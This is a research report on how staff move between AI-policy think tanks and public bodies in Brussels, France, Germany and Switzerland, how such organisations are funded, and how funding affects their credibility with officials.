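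Caroli and Evas entered the EU institutions years before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so Caroli can't have learned about the Act at Italianieuropei. Because she later led technical negotiations on it for Benifei, she must have learned most of what she knows about AI law inside the European Parliament. Her time at the Italian Parliament is a more obvious preparation for an MEP's office than her time at Italianieuropei.

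Other early recruits came from outside think tanks. Simon Möller joined the safety unit from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz joined from UK AISI. Grosse-Holz, who has a background in biology, is now the Office's lead on AI safety, according to CPDP's *Friederike Grosse-Holz*. Transformer chose these recruits as examples of top technical talent, so they are weak evidence of who fills the ordinary posts.

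The two enforcement units have only 71 people, so a researcher could look up nearly all of them. This would show what share of the regulators came from NGOs, but not what share of NGO staff become regulators, which could be very different. Suppose that 14 of the 71 had once worked for an NGO, and that those NGOs had lost 400 employees over the same period (both numbers are invented). A fifth of the enforcement staff would then have an NGO background, but only about one in 30 of the employees who left the NGOs would have joined the units.

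### What research on Brussels careers adds

Academic work on careers in Brussels has focused on corporate lobbyists. In *Sliding doors in Brussels* (2016), the political scientists David Coen and Matia Vannoni traced the careers of EU affairs managers, who represent firms to the EU institutions. They found that careers in EU public office and in these corporate jobs were largely separate, with much less movement between them than the American idea of a "revolving door" would suggest.

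This is a useful warning against assuming that everyone in Brussels changes sides every few years, but it doesn't directly apply to AI NGOs. Coen and Vannoni looked at where people in company jobs had come from, whereas the "training ground" claim is about where NGO staff go next. Companies can also promote an affairs manager internally for decades, while an NGO of 20 people has few senior jobs, so its staff have to leave sooner if they want to advance.

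The AI Office is also unusual in having quickly recruited many specialists on temporary contracts. A traditional Commission career starts with a competition and can last until retirement, which keeps officials and outsiders apart. With temporary contracts, people will probably move in and out of the AI Office more often than they did in the Commission of 2016.

### From the institutions to think tanks

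Caroli is one example of the opposite move. By August 2025 she was a senior fellow at CSIS, a think tank in Washington, and interviewed Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, at a public event (transcript in CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, 2025). CSIS gained someone who had negotiated the Act line by line, which is experience a junior analyst could not have gained from outside.

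Cornelia Kutterer gained some early experience in the European Parliament, later led the legal department of the European consumer organisation BEUC, spent years on technology policy at Microsoft and now advises SaferAI, according to Lexxion's *Cornelia Kutterer*. She has moved both into and out of NGOs, so it would be misleading to treat any single move as proof of where these organisations send people or get them from.

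Charlotte Stix worked in the Commission's robotics and AI unit and coordinated its expert group on AI, then moved to doctoral research at Eindhoven, according to Knowledge4Innovation's *Charlotte Stix*. Stix now advises the Commission as one of 60 independent experts on the AI Act's Scientific Panel. The panel helps the AI Office assess the risks of general-purpose models, and its members serve for 24 months, according to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. A seat gives an established researcher a say in enforcement without changing employer, so it shouldn't count as a move into the institutions.

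Secondments are designed so that staff return to their home employer. Norway seconded Moltzau to the AI Office. He has since returned to Norway and works in the government's AI unit, according to a later version of the Centre for Science and Policy page, so the unit has someone who knows how the Office works.

Under the EU's staff rules, officials generally have to tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if the job is related to their recent work and could conflict with the institution's interests. An AI Office official who had investigated a developer and then joined an NGO campaigning against that developer would be an obvious case for conditions. NGOs may want the official's confidential knowledge as much as a competitor would, even though they have no commercial interest in the investigation's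 result.

The six-year limit on contracts will probably lead more staff to move from the AI Office to think tanks. Someone who joined the AI Office as a contract agent in spring 2025 has to leave by spring 2031, unless they pass a competition or get another kind of contract. By then they will have worked on the AI Act for longer than most think tank staff ever do, and think tanks are among the few employers outside industry that will want that experience.

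## France, Germany and Switzerland

Analysts who don't want to move to Brussels or London can look for a government job at home. France and Germany now each have a national AI safety body, and Geneva hosts many of the international talks on AI. But each country has only a few organisations that work on AI risk, and there is even less public evidence about their former staff than there is for UK organisations.

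### A handful of small organisations

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris had a team of seven in early 2026, according to the CV of its executive director, Segerie (2026). The team divides its time between French policy, the EU's AI Act and an international campaign for "red lines", binding limits on AI that states would agree on. In May 2026 CeSIA advertised three more jobs in *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026). It teaches more than most such organisations do. It grew out of the ML4Good short courses and, as CeSIA said at its launch, runs accredited courses on AI safety for students at leading French universities. France's other specialist, SaferAI, is more technical and campaigns less.

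CeSIA says it advises "decision-makers at the highest levels" in France but doesn't name them. Segerie's CV lists two presentations at the French Senate, including one in front of the minister for AI, and 11 citations of CeSIA in the consultation report for the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

The KIRA Center in Berlin seems to be smaller still. Its June 2026 entry in the German lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Lobbyregister, 2026), names three people who lobby, and their lobbying in 2025 equalled 2.25 full-time jobs. KIRA has asked the government to support rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, set up an AI security institute and expand German computing capacity. It sent papers on the institute and computing capacity to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and several ministries.

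Sending a ministry a paper is a much weaker tie than advising it. KIRA's paper on the institute, *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025), was a three-page newspaper column. KIRA sent it to four government departments the day it was published. The register doesn't show whether anyone there had asked for it or replied.

Germany's other main organisation, interface, is older and covers far more than AI risk. It says its staff were still appearing regularly in the press in October 2026.

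In Switzerland, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance works mainly with diplomats. It began in Geneva in 2021 with a focus on global catastrophic risks and has since narrowed to AI, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. It researches international AI governance and teaches diplomats and civil servants about frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Luma's *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, an event page, describes it as a neutral facilitator of UN processes such as the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The institute therefore trains people who already hold public office rather than newcomers to policy work.

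It is unclear how large the institute is now, or whether Pour Demain, another Swiss think tank interested in AI policy, is still active.

### French examinations and contracts

France has a reputation for a closed civil service because permanent officials normally enter through a competitive examination, the *concours*. In 2024, 4.9 candidates sat the state's external examinations for each one who passed, according to DGAFP's *Les recrutements externes de fonctionnaires de l'État en 2024*. This average covers everyone from teachers to tax inspectors, so it is a poor guide to the odds of getting a policy job in a ministry. The "third competition", a version for people with several years' experience outside the public service, offered only 2,100 posts, and an NGO analyst would have to prepare for papers in which AI policy is at most a small part.

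Contract staff, who are hired without the entrance examination, account for 77 per cent of entries to the French public service and 52 per cent of exits, according to *Montée en puissance des agents contractuels dans la fonction publique* (2026), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. Those figures include hospitals and local authorities, so the share in ministries may be quite different. But the law does let the state fill permanent posts on contract, through a selection procedure described in fonction-publique.gouv.fr's *Le recrutement par contrat*. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes the rules on contract hiring as relatively flexible.

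In 2025, the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advertised a junior policy post that would suit many NGO analysts, titled *Chargé de mission affaires politique transverse junior*. It was for someone with a master's degree and one to five years' experience, and was open to contract staff as well as civil servants and military personnel.

ANSSI also belongs to INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. The other members are Inria (a computer science research institute), PEReN (a government team that analyses digital platforms) and LNE (a measurement laboratory). The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE) lead INESIA, according to LNE (2025). An outsider would probably join INESIA through one of its four members. Inria, for example, told applicants for a contract on a European AI project that a new contract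 at INESIA might follow.

More senior posts suit NGO analysts less well. In April 2025 the economy ministry's DGE advertised for a deputy to the national AI coordinator (*Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). Contract staff could apply with a CV and a letter, but DGE wanted an experienced candidate. An NGO analyst could write the briefing notes and help with reports to ministers and Parliament, but would be much less familiar with tracking contracts and spending under a €1.5 billion investment programme. None of the nine initial duties specifically concerned AI safety, and DGE warned that the post's scope and permanence might change within six months.

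Language and nationality may exclude more people than the examination does. CeSIA told applicants in May 2026 that they didn't need French. An Italian who works there in English could learn a lot about French policy and still be unable to draft a note for a French minister. Some posts are also reserved for French citizens. The data protection authority, for instance, restricted a permanent AI engineering job to French nationals because it classed the job as involving state sovereignty, according to Job Today's copy of the advert, *Ingénieure / ingénieur IA au service de l'intelligence artificielle*.

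### German career tracks and a new institute

The German federal administration employs *Beamte*, civil servants who normally have tenure for life, and ordinary employees covered by a collective agreement. For both groups, a post's level depends heavily on formal qualifications. Policy officers in ministries belong to the "higher service", which normally requires a master's degree. An analyst with a bachelor's degree and four years of excellent work at a think tank would usually have to start one level down, where staff mostly handle casework.

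Outsiders usually join a German ministry as employees, often on fixed-term contracts. German law lets an employer fix a contract's term for up to two years without giving a reason, and for longer if the work is a temporary project. A project post is the most realistic way in for someone from KIRA or interface, and it is hardly less secure than the two-year contract interface offers. But it may end just as the person has learned how the ministry works.

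The obvious new employer is AISI Deutschland, the German AI safety and security institute. The digital and interior ministries opened it in Berlin on 31 August 2026 as a "think and do tank" without regulatory powers, according to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). For now, it offers few jobs to outsiders. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "virtual institution" that draws on existing capacity at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency, so most of its first staff probably worked for the state already.

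The government plans to expand the institute in a second phase, and the rules on pay will affect whom it can hire. Federally funded bodies normally can't pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a state-owned company, like the innovation agency SPRIND, which can decide for itself on exceptions to this rule. The digital industry association Bitkom also wants competitive salaries. In *Deutsches AI Security Institute* (2026), it argues that the institute should work like a start-up inside government and receive funding in stages as it recruits top specialists. In July the government said it could not yet give details of the institute's legal form.

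The pay cap matters much more to engineers than to policy analysts. A first job in the federal higher service already pays more than interface offered a policy researcher in early 2026. If the government follows Bitkom's advice, the extra money will go to people with a technical or scientific reputation. A generalist from a think tank may then find the institute no easier to join than a ministry.

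### Swiss contracts and languages

Of the three countries, Switzerland has the most open formal rules for government employment. It has no general entrance examination for federal jobs, and it abolished tenure for nearly all federal staff in the early 2000s. Federal offices advertise vacancies and hire on contracts, much as NGOs do, and foreigners can apply for many posts.

Language is the harder requirement for Swiss federal jobs. Employees must know a second official language as well as their job demands, managers need more, and the government sets targets for the shares of staff who are native speakers of German, French, Italian and Romansh. To do policy work in Bern, someone who has worked in English at the Simon Institute would need to write well in German or French, and probably follow a meeting in the other.

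The Swiss diplomatic service is the most natural employer for someone with the Simon Institute's contacts, but it is also the most closed, since it takes only Swiss citizens and selects them through its own competition. Analysts without Swiss citizenship are ineligible even if they know many of the UN missions in Geneva, though an international organisation might hire them.

### Moves and looser ties

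Several people from these organisations have held public roles, but most are temporary or part-time. The table draws on Segerie's CV, KIRA's register entry and two short biographies (AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera* and Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*). The International AI Safety Report, which appears twice, is a scientific review that governments commissioned.

| Person | Organisation | Public role | Type of tie |
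|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed alumni | CeSIA and ML4Good | Jobs at the EU AI Office | Move into an EU body |
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | CeSIA | Evaluator of manipulation risks for the AI Office, 2026–2028; member of an OECD expert network | Contract work and expert group |
| Daniel Privitera | KIRA | Vice-chair for the safety chapter of the EU code of practice; lead writer of the International AI Safety Report | Expert roles |
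| Philip Fox | KIRA | Co-author of the International AI Safety Report | Expert role |
| Anton Leicht | KIRA | Assistant to a member of the German parliament until December 2022 | Earlier job in parliament |

The table shows no named person moving from a think tank into a French, German or Swiss ministry or agency. It isn't based on a systematic search of former employees' careers, though, so such moves may well exist. Sabrina Küspert's move from interface's predecessor to the European Commission in Brussels is the clearest case from any of the three countries.

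The AI Office row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Segerie writes that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good, but doesn't define such a career or say how many alumni work at the AI Office. ML4Good has run courses across Europe and Latin America, so the alumni there may never have worked for CeSIA or even lived in France. The other employers listed are companies, research bodies and training programmes. The list includes no French ministry, but it is only a selection.

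Leicht's case illustrates a bias in German records. The lobby register covers lobbyists' earlier work for parliament or government, because the public has an interest in former insiders who lobby. It doesn't record where lobbyists go next. A researcher could find out by comparing dated versions of KIRA's entry and looking up anyone no longer listed.

The expert roles can still matter more than a junior post. As vice-chair, Privitera helped lead the drafting of the code's rules on severe risks, which few new ministry recruits would be allowed to do. The regulator pays Segerie's consortium to evaluate risks. But both men got these roles as directors of their organisations, which makes them poor evidence of what a junior colleague could expect.

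Swiss officials also consult outsiders directly. On 1 April 2026 two ambassadors, one from the communications office and one from the foreign ministry, helped moderate an invitation-only discussion of the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027. Participants came from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026).

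A German government decision matches part of a KIRA proposal, though KIRA's influence on it is uncertain. In March 2025 Fox and Leicht complained that only Germany and Italy were missing from the international network of AI safety institutes. Fifteen months later the government decided to found an institute with the scientific, non-regulatory role that KIRA had proposed. KIRA's requests for a state-owned company and an exemption from the pay cap are still undecided. But Germany had already agreed to the idea of an institute at the Seoul summit in 2024, and *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) traces wider German interest to a debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos against the country's banks.

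### Why national moves are hard to find

Closed civil services only partly explain the scarcity of known moves from these organisations into government. France has the most formal entrance examination of the three countries, but it also advertises AI and cybersecurity posts to contract staff. Switzerland has no such examination, yet no move into its government has come to light either. Degree, language and citizenship requirements keep some people out, but a French graduate at CeSIA or a German with a master's degree at KIRA would meet them.

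France and Germany assembled their national AI safety bodies from existing agencies, so the first jobs went largely to people those agencies already employed. The UK instead created a new organisation and quickly recruited outsiders. How a government sets up its institute may therefore matter more to NGO staff than its general hiring rules.

The small number of organisations is probably the main reason so few moves into government are known. CeSIA has seven staff and KIRA has three lobbyists, ten people in all. If a quarter of them left each year and one leaver in five joined the national government (both rates are invented), the two organisations together would produce one move every two years, which an outsider could easily miss. At the same rates, CLTR alone, with more than 20 staff, would produce at least one move a year in London.

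This explanation works less well for interface, which is larger and older. If ministries regularly hire technology policy staff from German think tanks, such moves should appear among interface's former employees, although many of them will not have worked on AI.

Brussels attracts people from both France and Germany. The AI Office is the only regulator on CeSIA's list, Küspert went to the Commission, and Segerie and Privitera both took on work connected with the AI Act. This is partly because the AI Office was hiring in 2024, before INESIA existed and two years before AISI Deutschland opened. An analyst in Berlin who wanted to work on frontier models for a public body that year had almost nowhere to apply at home.

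Geneva plausibly attracts policy staff, but the evidence for this is the Simon Institute's choice of work, not anyone's career. The city hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in summer 2026 (Wyckoff, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026), so a specialist in AI diplomacy has good reason to seek work at the UN before the Swiss federal administration. None of the people traced here went to London, which is consistent with UK AISI's nationality rules for policy jobs.

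The second phase of AISI Deutschland will help distinguish between these explanations. If it advertises policy posts in Berlin and analysts from KIRA and interface take them, then few moved earlier mainly because there were few suitable jobs. If they still leave for the AI Office, something other than a lack of jobs in Berlin is drawing them to Brussels.

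## Who pays, according to accounts and registers

Junior posts at the six organisations described at the start are funded mostly by private foundations. How much outsiders can find out about these donors depends on where an organisation lobbies. In Berlin, it must publish its large donors and annual accounts, and in Brussels, its large donors. In London, a think tank that lobbies for itself doesn't have to register.

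### What an NGO declares in Brussels

An NGO in the EU's Transparency Register must report its total budget for the last financial year and its types of funding, such as grants or membership fees. It must also name each donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of the budget, and state the amount. An NGO with a budget of €2 million must name a donor of €250,000 but not one of €150,000. An NGO funded equally by eleven foundations wouldn't have to name any of them.

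The entry also lists the laws the NGO tries to influence, its publications and events on them, and the official forums it takes part in. Transparency International EU's *List of publicly available information on EU grants for NGO* (2025) marks all of this "self-reported only". The register's secretariat checks some entries and can remove an organisation, but it doesn't audit accounts. Some checks start with a complaint. For example, Corporate Europe Observatory accused MCC Brussels, a think tank backed by Viktor Orbán, of breaking financial disclosure rules, according to DeSmog's *Orbán-Backed Think Tank Breached Lobbying Rules, Claims EU Watchdog*. LobbyFacts wants a legally binding register with effective penalties for false entries.

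Since September 2021, NGOs and think tanks have declared their whole budget, while companies declare only what they spend on lobbying. A think tank that spends €5 million a year, mostly on research, can therefore look like a bigger lobbyist than a company that spends €1 million on lobbying. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* calls such comparisons "factually misleading". An NGO can avoid the problem by voluntarily stating its lobbying spending in its entry. The Future of Life Institute did this, reporting that it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and a consultancy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*.

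The Commission publishes an organisation's registration number with every meeting it discloses, which makes it fairly easy to match the organisation's meetings to its funding. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), for instance, prints its number in its annual report and says it met the cabinet of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis about the Biotech Act. A reader can search the Commission's list for that number, confirm the date and subject, and look up CFG's budget and large donors. LobbyFacts does the matching automatically. Its page *Stichting Open Future* shows that the digital policy think tank's staff spent the equivalent of 1.6 full-time jobs on EU lobbying and had no high-level meetings.

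These counts leave out many officials. For years the Commission published only the meetings of Commissioners, their cabinets and its directors-general. Since January 2025 it has also published those of other managers, down to heads of unit. Ordinary policy officers, the officials a junior analyst is most likely to meet, are still exempt.

### Records in London and Berlin

In England and Wales, a charity's accounts must separate restricted funds, which a donor has tied to a purpose, from unrestricted ones. The accounts generally don't have to name private donors. A non-profit company that isn't a charity files its accounts with Companies House. If it is small, it may leave out its income and spending, but outsiders can still see what it owned and owed at the end of the year.

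The UK's lobbying register covers only consultants who contact ministers or permanent secretaries on behalf of paying clients, so the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and the Ada Lovelace Institute don't have to register to speak for themselves. Ministries publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but the lists don't include registration numbers that readers could use to look up a budget, so anyone who finds CLTR there has to look elsewhere for its funders.

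The German Lobbyregister is much more informative. Its entry for interface gives lobbying spending of between €30,001 and €40,000 in 2025, and staff time equal to 0.3 of a full-time job. The entry also lists interface's large donors, describes what the German Foreign Office paid for and links to the full accounts. It shows that lobbying is a tiny part of what interface does, which nobody could work out from the total budget required in Brussels.

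### What the six organisations receive

The income figure for interface comes from its *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, the accounts attached to that entry. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) lists its main funders in its *Funding principles*. Kindora's *Future Society Inc* compiles The Future Society's US tax filings, and the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database* lists one grant to Ada. For CLTR, the EA Forum gives only totals up to June 2022. An appraisal on Manifund, a website where donors explain their grants, mentions SaferAI's funding. A dash means these sources give no figure.

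| Organisation | Latest income | Largest known funders | Share from the largest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | – | Nuffield Foundation (amount –); European AI & Society Fund, €80,000 over two years from 2026 | – | European AI & Society Fund |
| Centre for Future Generations | €5.58 million (2025) | Dreamery, Tanka and Powoki foundations (amounts –) | – | Centre for Future Generations |
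| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | – | Survival and Flourishing Fund, over $2.8 million up to June 2022 | – | EA Forum |
| The Future Society | $3.4 million (tax year 2024) | Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $1.8 million in two grants, years not given | – | Kindora |
| interface | €2.37 million (2025) | Stiftung Mercator, €890,001–900,000; Carl Zeiss Stiftung and German Foreign Office, €260,001–270,000 each | About 38% | interface; Lobbyregister |
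| SaferAI | – | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Manifund |

Only interface's records allow a rough calculation of the largest funder's share of income. Mercator's share of interface's 2025 income was 38 per cent, but this figure is approximate because interface probably counted about €366,000 in unspent donations from 2024 as 2025 income. Mercator gave about 55 per cent of the new donations in 2025.

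SaferAI is the least open of the six about its donors. In early 2025 it told Adam Gleave, who was considering a grant to it, that it couldn't publish a detailed list. It said only that it had several institutional and private funders from the AI safety field, and that it might share more in private. Readers of its ratings have good reason to ask whether anyone with a stake in the rated companies funds the work. Gleave still gave SaferAI most of a remaining budget of about $125,000, despite worrying that its inexperienced leaders had taken on too many projects.

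The Future Society's largest recorded funder is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds hand over money and later recommend who should get it. The tax filings list only the foundation, so the original donor is not known. Kindora gives a total of $4.5 million from five funders, but the five amounts it lists add up to about $2.1 million.

Some think tanks go further than the EU register requires and name the funders behind such intermediaries. Friends of Europe, a Brussels think tank outside the six, names the "ultimate funder" of its projects even when the money arrives through a partner. Its *List of Partners in 2025* (2026) puts both Google and China's mission to the EU in the €101,000 to €250,000 band.

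### Core funding and project grants

An organisation can spend core funding on whatever it needs, including rent, managers' salaries and the time senior staff spend on junior colleagues' drafts. A project grant pays for agreed work on a set subject, and the posts it funds often end when the grant does.

On its *Financial Transparency* page, interface labels each of its 2024 grants by whether the money was restricted. Unrestricted money, most of it from the Hewlett Foundation and the philanthropic organisation Luminate, came to €1.25 million, or 46 per cent of the amounts listed. Another 22 per cent was designated for a programme, and nearly all the rest was restricted, including all the public grants and fees for commissioned work.

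These percentages depend on which total is right. The page gives interface's 2024 income as €1.86 million, the accounts give €2.33 million, and the listed grants add up to €2.73 million. The most likely explanation is timing, because a foundation can pay several years' funding at once, but interface doesn't reconcile the figures.

According to the same page, no company may provide more than 5 per cent of the budget, and interface doesn't use corporate funds for individual projects. Yet the page lists €10,000 from HiSolutions, an IT security consultancy, designated for cybersecurity policy. This may comply with the rule on projects, since a programme is broader than a project, but it is close to what the rule seems meant to prevent.

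A think tank's largest donors can change from one year to the next. Hewlett was interface's biggest funder in 2024, with €606,000. In 2025 it was not among the donors who gave more than 10 per cent of the total, while Mercator's contribution almost tripled. Hewlett may have paid for both years in advance. Still, an employer can't safely offer someone a permanent post based on one such grant.

Project grants also determine what junior staff work on. The Carl Zeiss money is for research on the AI workforce in Germany and Europe, and it may well pay for the student assistant interface hired for "AI Workforce & Innovation". The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) reports that the fund's grantees most wanted core funding over several years. Some said that without it they had to offer "short-term, borderline precarious contracts". This helps explain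 the short contracts in the job adverts, and why even an employer who wants to train people may not manage to.

### CFG's 2025 accounts

CFG spent €7.28 million in 2025 on an income of €5.58 million and drew the other €1.70 million from its reserves. About €3.9 million went on staff and contractors, and €1.5 million on delivering programmes. CFG is no longer small by Brussels standards. The European Policy Centre, an established think tank there, reports in *Financing* that its income that year was €5.82 million.

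CFG consists of a Dutch foundation, which receives most of the money, and a Belgian association. The Dutch foundation's figures for three years come from Centre for Future Generations (2024) and Centre for Future Generations' *Standard form publication requirement*. These figures are slightly lower than the totals for the whole organisation.

| Dutch foundation | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
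| Income | €2.66 million | €3.73 million | €5.42 million |
| Spending | €1.96 million | €4.80 million | €7.12 million |
| Result | +€0.70 million | −€1.07 million | −€1.71 million |

CFG's income doubled in two years, but its spending rose to more than three and a half times its 2023 level. CFG says it planned the deficit, using its reserve to grow before it had confirmed the income to pay for that growth. That is a reasonable use of a reserve, but CFG can't repeat it, because the reserve fell from €2.82 million to €0.46 million during 2025, leaving enough for less than four weeks of spending. The reserve also fell by about €0.65 million more than the deficit, which the form doesn't explain. The European Policy Centre roughly broke even and had €1.69 million in equity, enough for more than three months of spending.

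To spend as much in 2026 as in 2025, CFG would have to raise about €1.7 million more than it did in 2025. It says it will stay its present size and seek a wider range of funders. New money often comes with conditions, so CFG's next junior posts will probably depend more on particular projects than its earlier ones did.

The form lists two thirds of the Dutch foundation's spending, €4.77 million, only as "Gifts", without naming the recipients. Most of this probably went to the Belgian association that runs the Brussels office. The form also seems to class another €0.94 million as lobbying and advocacy, a figure that CFG doesn't have to give the EU register.

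### CFG and "primary" government funding

CFG states that it accepts no "primary funding" from governments or corporations. It doesn't define "primary". The word could mean that no government may be the main funder of CFG as a whole, or that none may be the main funder of any single project.

The difference matters because of SAFEGEOGOV, a CFG project with the University of Leeds and the OECD. It examines how states might govern attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a taxpayer-funded public body, pays for it. The project breaks the rule if the rule covers each project, but complies easily if the rule covers CFG as a whole, since CFG gets nearly all its income from other non-profits.

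Centre for Future Generations' *CFG among the first Belgian nonprofits recognised by Effectief Geven*, a press release of September 2026, leaves out the word "primary" and states that CFG "does not accept funding from corporations, governments or political parties". This claim is much harder to defend. Most readers would take it to mean that CFG gets no public money, though CFG could argue that the agency chooses its projects independently of ministers, or that the money came through the university. The longer version is more accurate and also mentions that CFG now wants grants from research agencies and public institutions.

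CFG is more open about its private backers' politics. It accepts no money from political parties but discloses that its seed funder, the Dreamery Foundation, has supported pro-climate and pro-European parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at the European level. The Dreamery money is part of the philanthropy of Steven Schuurman, CFG's co-founder and board chair. A donor who chairs the board can influence an organisation's priorities without attaching conditions to a grant.

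### The main funders and their aims

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it also advises more than 20 other donors. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, invited work on technical governance, government policy, company policy, international agreements, law and strategy. It excluded projects without major relevance to global catastrophic risk, so a study of errors in welfare software would not normally qualify.

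Coefficient Giving also offered to fund fellowships and mentoring that prepare people for jobs in AI governance. Moving people into influential posts is thus partly a funder's strategy, not just a side effect of think tank work. A first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and the standard is higher for general support than for projects. Established organisations can receive more, as when Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) $2,995,207 in general support in February 2025. Open Philanthropy also funds organisations that don't focus on frontier risk, and gave interface €219,000 in 2024.

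The Survival and Flourishing Fund, CLTR's main known backer in its early years, also concentrates on catastrophic risk. Its largest donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 the fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations, roughly 86 per cent of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, so some of the money for stricter rules on AI companies comes from people who have invested in one.

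The Nuffield Foundation, by contrast, funds research on education, welfare and justice in the UK, and Ada's concern with public services follows from this. William Morris, the carmaker who became Lord Nuffield, endowed the foundation in 1943. Because the endowment produces income every year, Ada's core funding is probably more secure than that of an organisation that depends on successive grants.

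The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations and supports organisations that work on AI and fundamental rights. It says a few corporations have "captured the direction" of AI and wants to reclaim it for everyone. Its January 2026 grant to Ada pays for work with EU institutions, including the AI Office. Another grant, of €118,800, helps the consumer organisation ANEC bring AI specialists into the work of the standards committee JTC 21.

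The European AI & Society Fund is small. It gave out €2.4 million in 2025 and received 325 proposals, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about ten times as much for AI that year, though that figure covers the whole world. Eighteen foundations have since pledged €10 million, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

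The pooled fund's grantees still depend on the foundations behind it. In 2023, two thirds of them also received money directly from at least one of these foundations, and grantees relied especially on Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate for core funding. If one of those three changed its priorities, many organisations would have to cut staff at the same time.

### American money and the rules on foreign funding

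In 2025 Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative news organisation, examined who funds think tanks in Brussels. According to a summary by The Good Lobby (2025), it found that at least €115 million of about €350 million in funding came from American sources, which is about a third and more than from any other country. The Good Lobby also writes that more than a third of the think tanks have American funders, a separate claim that doesn't follow from these totals.

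Technology companies provided a small part of this money. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than €7 million on leading Brussels think tanks in 2023, or about 6 per cent of the American total if both figures cover the same year. The list of think tanks most dependent on American donors includes the World Resources Institute, the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council, all based in Washington. If the American total includes their worldwide budgets, it overstates how much American money funds work in Brussels.

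The figure for interface is close to the average. Three American funders, Hewlett, Coefficient Giving and Open Society Foundations, gave it €964,000 in 2024, or 35 per cent of the funding it listed. Google, Microsoft and Meta gave it nothing.

American money can also reach NGOs through European funds. The Ford Foundation gave $450,000 for the European AI & Society Fund's core costs from 2025 to 2028, according to the foundation's *Network of European Foundations for Innovative Cooperation*. An NGO that gets a grant from the fund would declare a European donor, even though Ford pays part of that donor's costs.

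New rules on foreign influence mostly don't cover grants from private American foundations, because they concern foreign states. The Commission has proposed a directive on lobbying on behalf of non-EU countries. According to its explanatory text, in a French version published by the Assemblée nationale, foreign ideas are welcome when their origin is open, but hidden interference is a danger. France already has a public register for anyone who promotes a foreign power's interests to its officials or the public. It was set up under a decree published in August 2025, according to Vie publique's *Un répertoire des activités d'influence étrangère* (2025). The UK opened a similar scheme in July 2025. A private American foundation isn't a foreign power, so a think tank with a grant from Coefficient Giving doesn't normally have to register under any of these rules.

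The EU's grants to NGOs have been more controversial. Some members of the European Parliament object that NGOs use EU money to lobby the EU, and in April 2025 the European Court of Auditors found that the information on these grants was unreliable. European Civic Forum's *Unprecedented attacks on NGOs in the EU* replies that a democracy needs public funding for civil society. The dispute has mattered little to CFG, which has relied on private donations, but it will matter more if CFG wins public grants.

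## How funding affects credibility with officials

Financial accounts and registers show who funds a think tank, but not whether officials care. Researchers have tested how officials judge the source of a report, and how other professionals react when they learn who funded a study. No known experiment has tested both among European officials who work on AI. The remaining evidence is press investigations and statements by people with an interest in the answer.

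### How officials judge a source

In the most useful experiment, Doberstein (2017, *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*) asked policy analysts in the provincial government of British Columbia, Canada, to rate the credibility of research summaries on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy. For half of the analysts, Doberstein randomly switched the authors' names but left the text unchanged, so any systematic difference in the ratings had to come from the names.

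A summary by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning Canadian think tank, had the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage papers. When analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300 per cent, according to *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein's own summary in Public Health Post. For illustration, if half the analysts had originally found the paper credible, about 80 per cent would have done so under the academic label. When Doberstein attributed a paper by Toronto economists to a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68 per cent, which would lower a hypothetical starting figure of 80 per cent to about 56.

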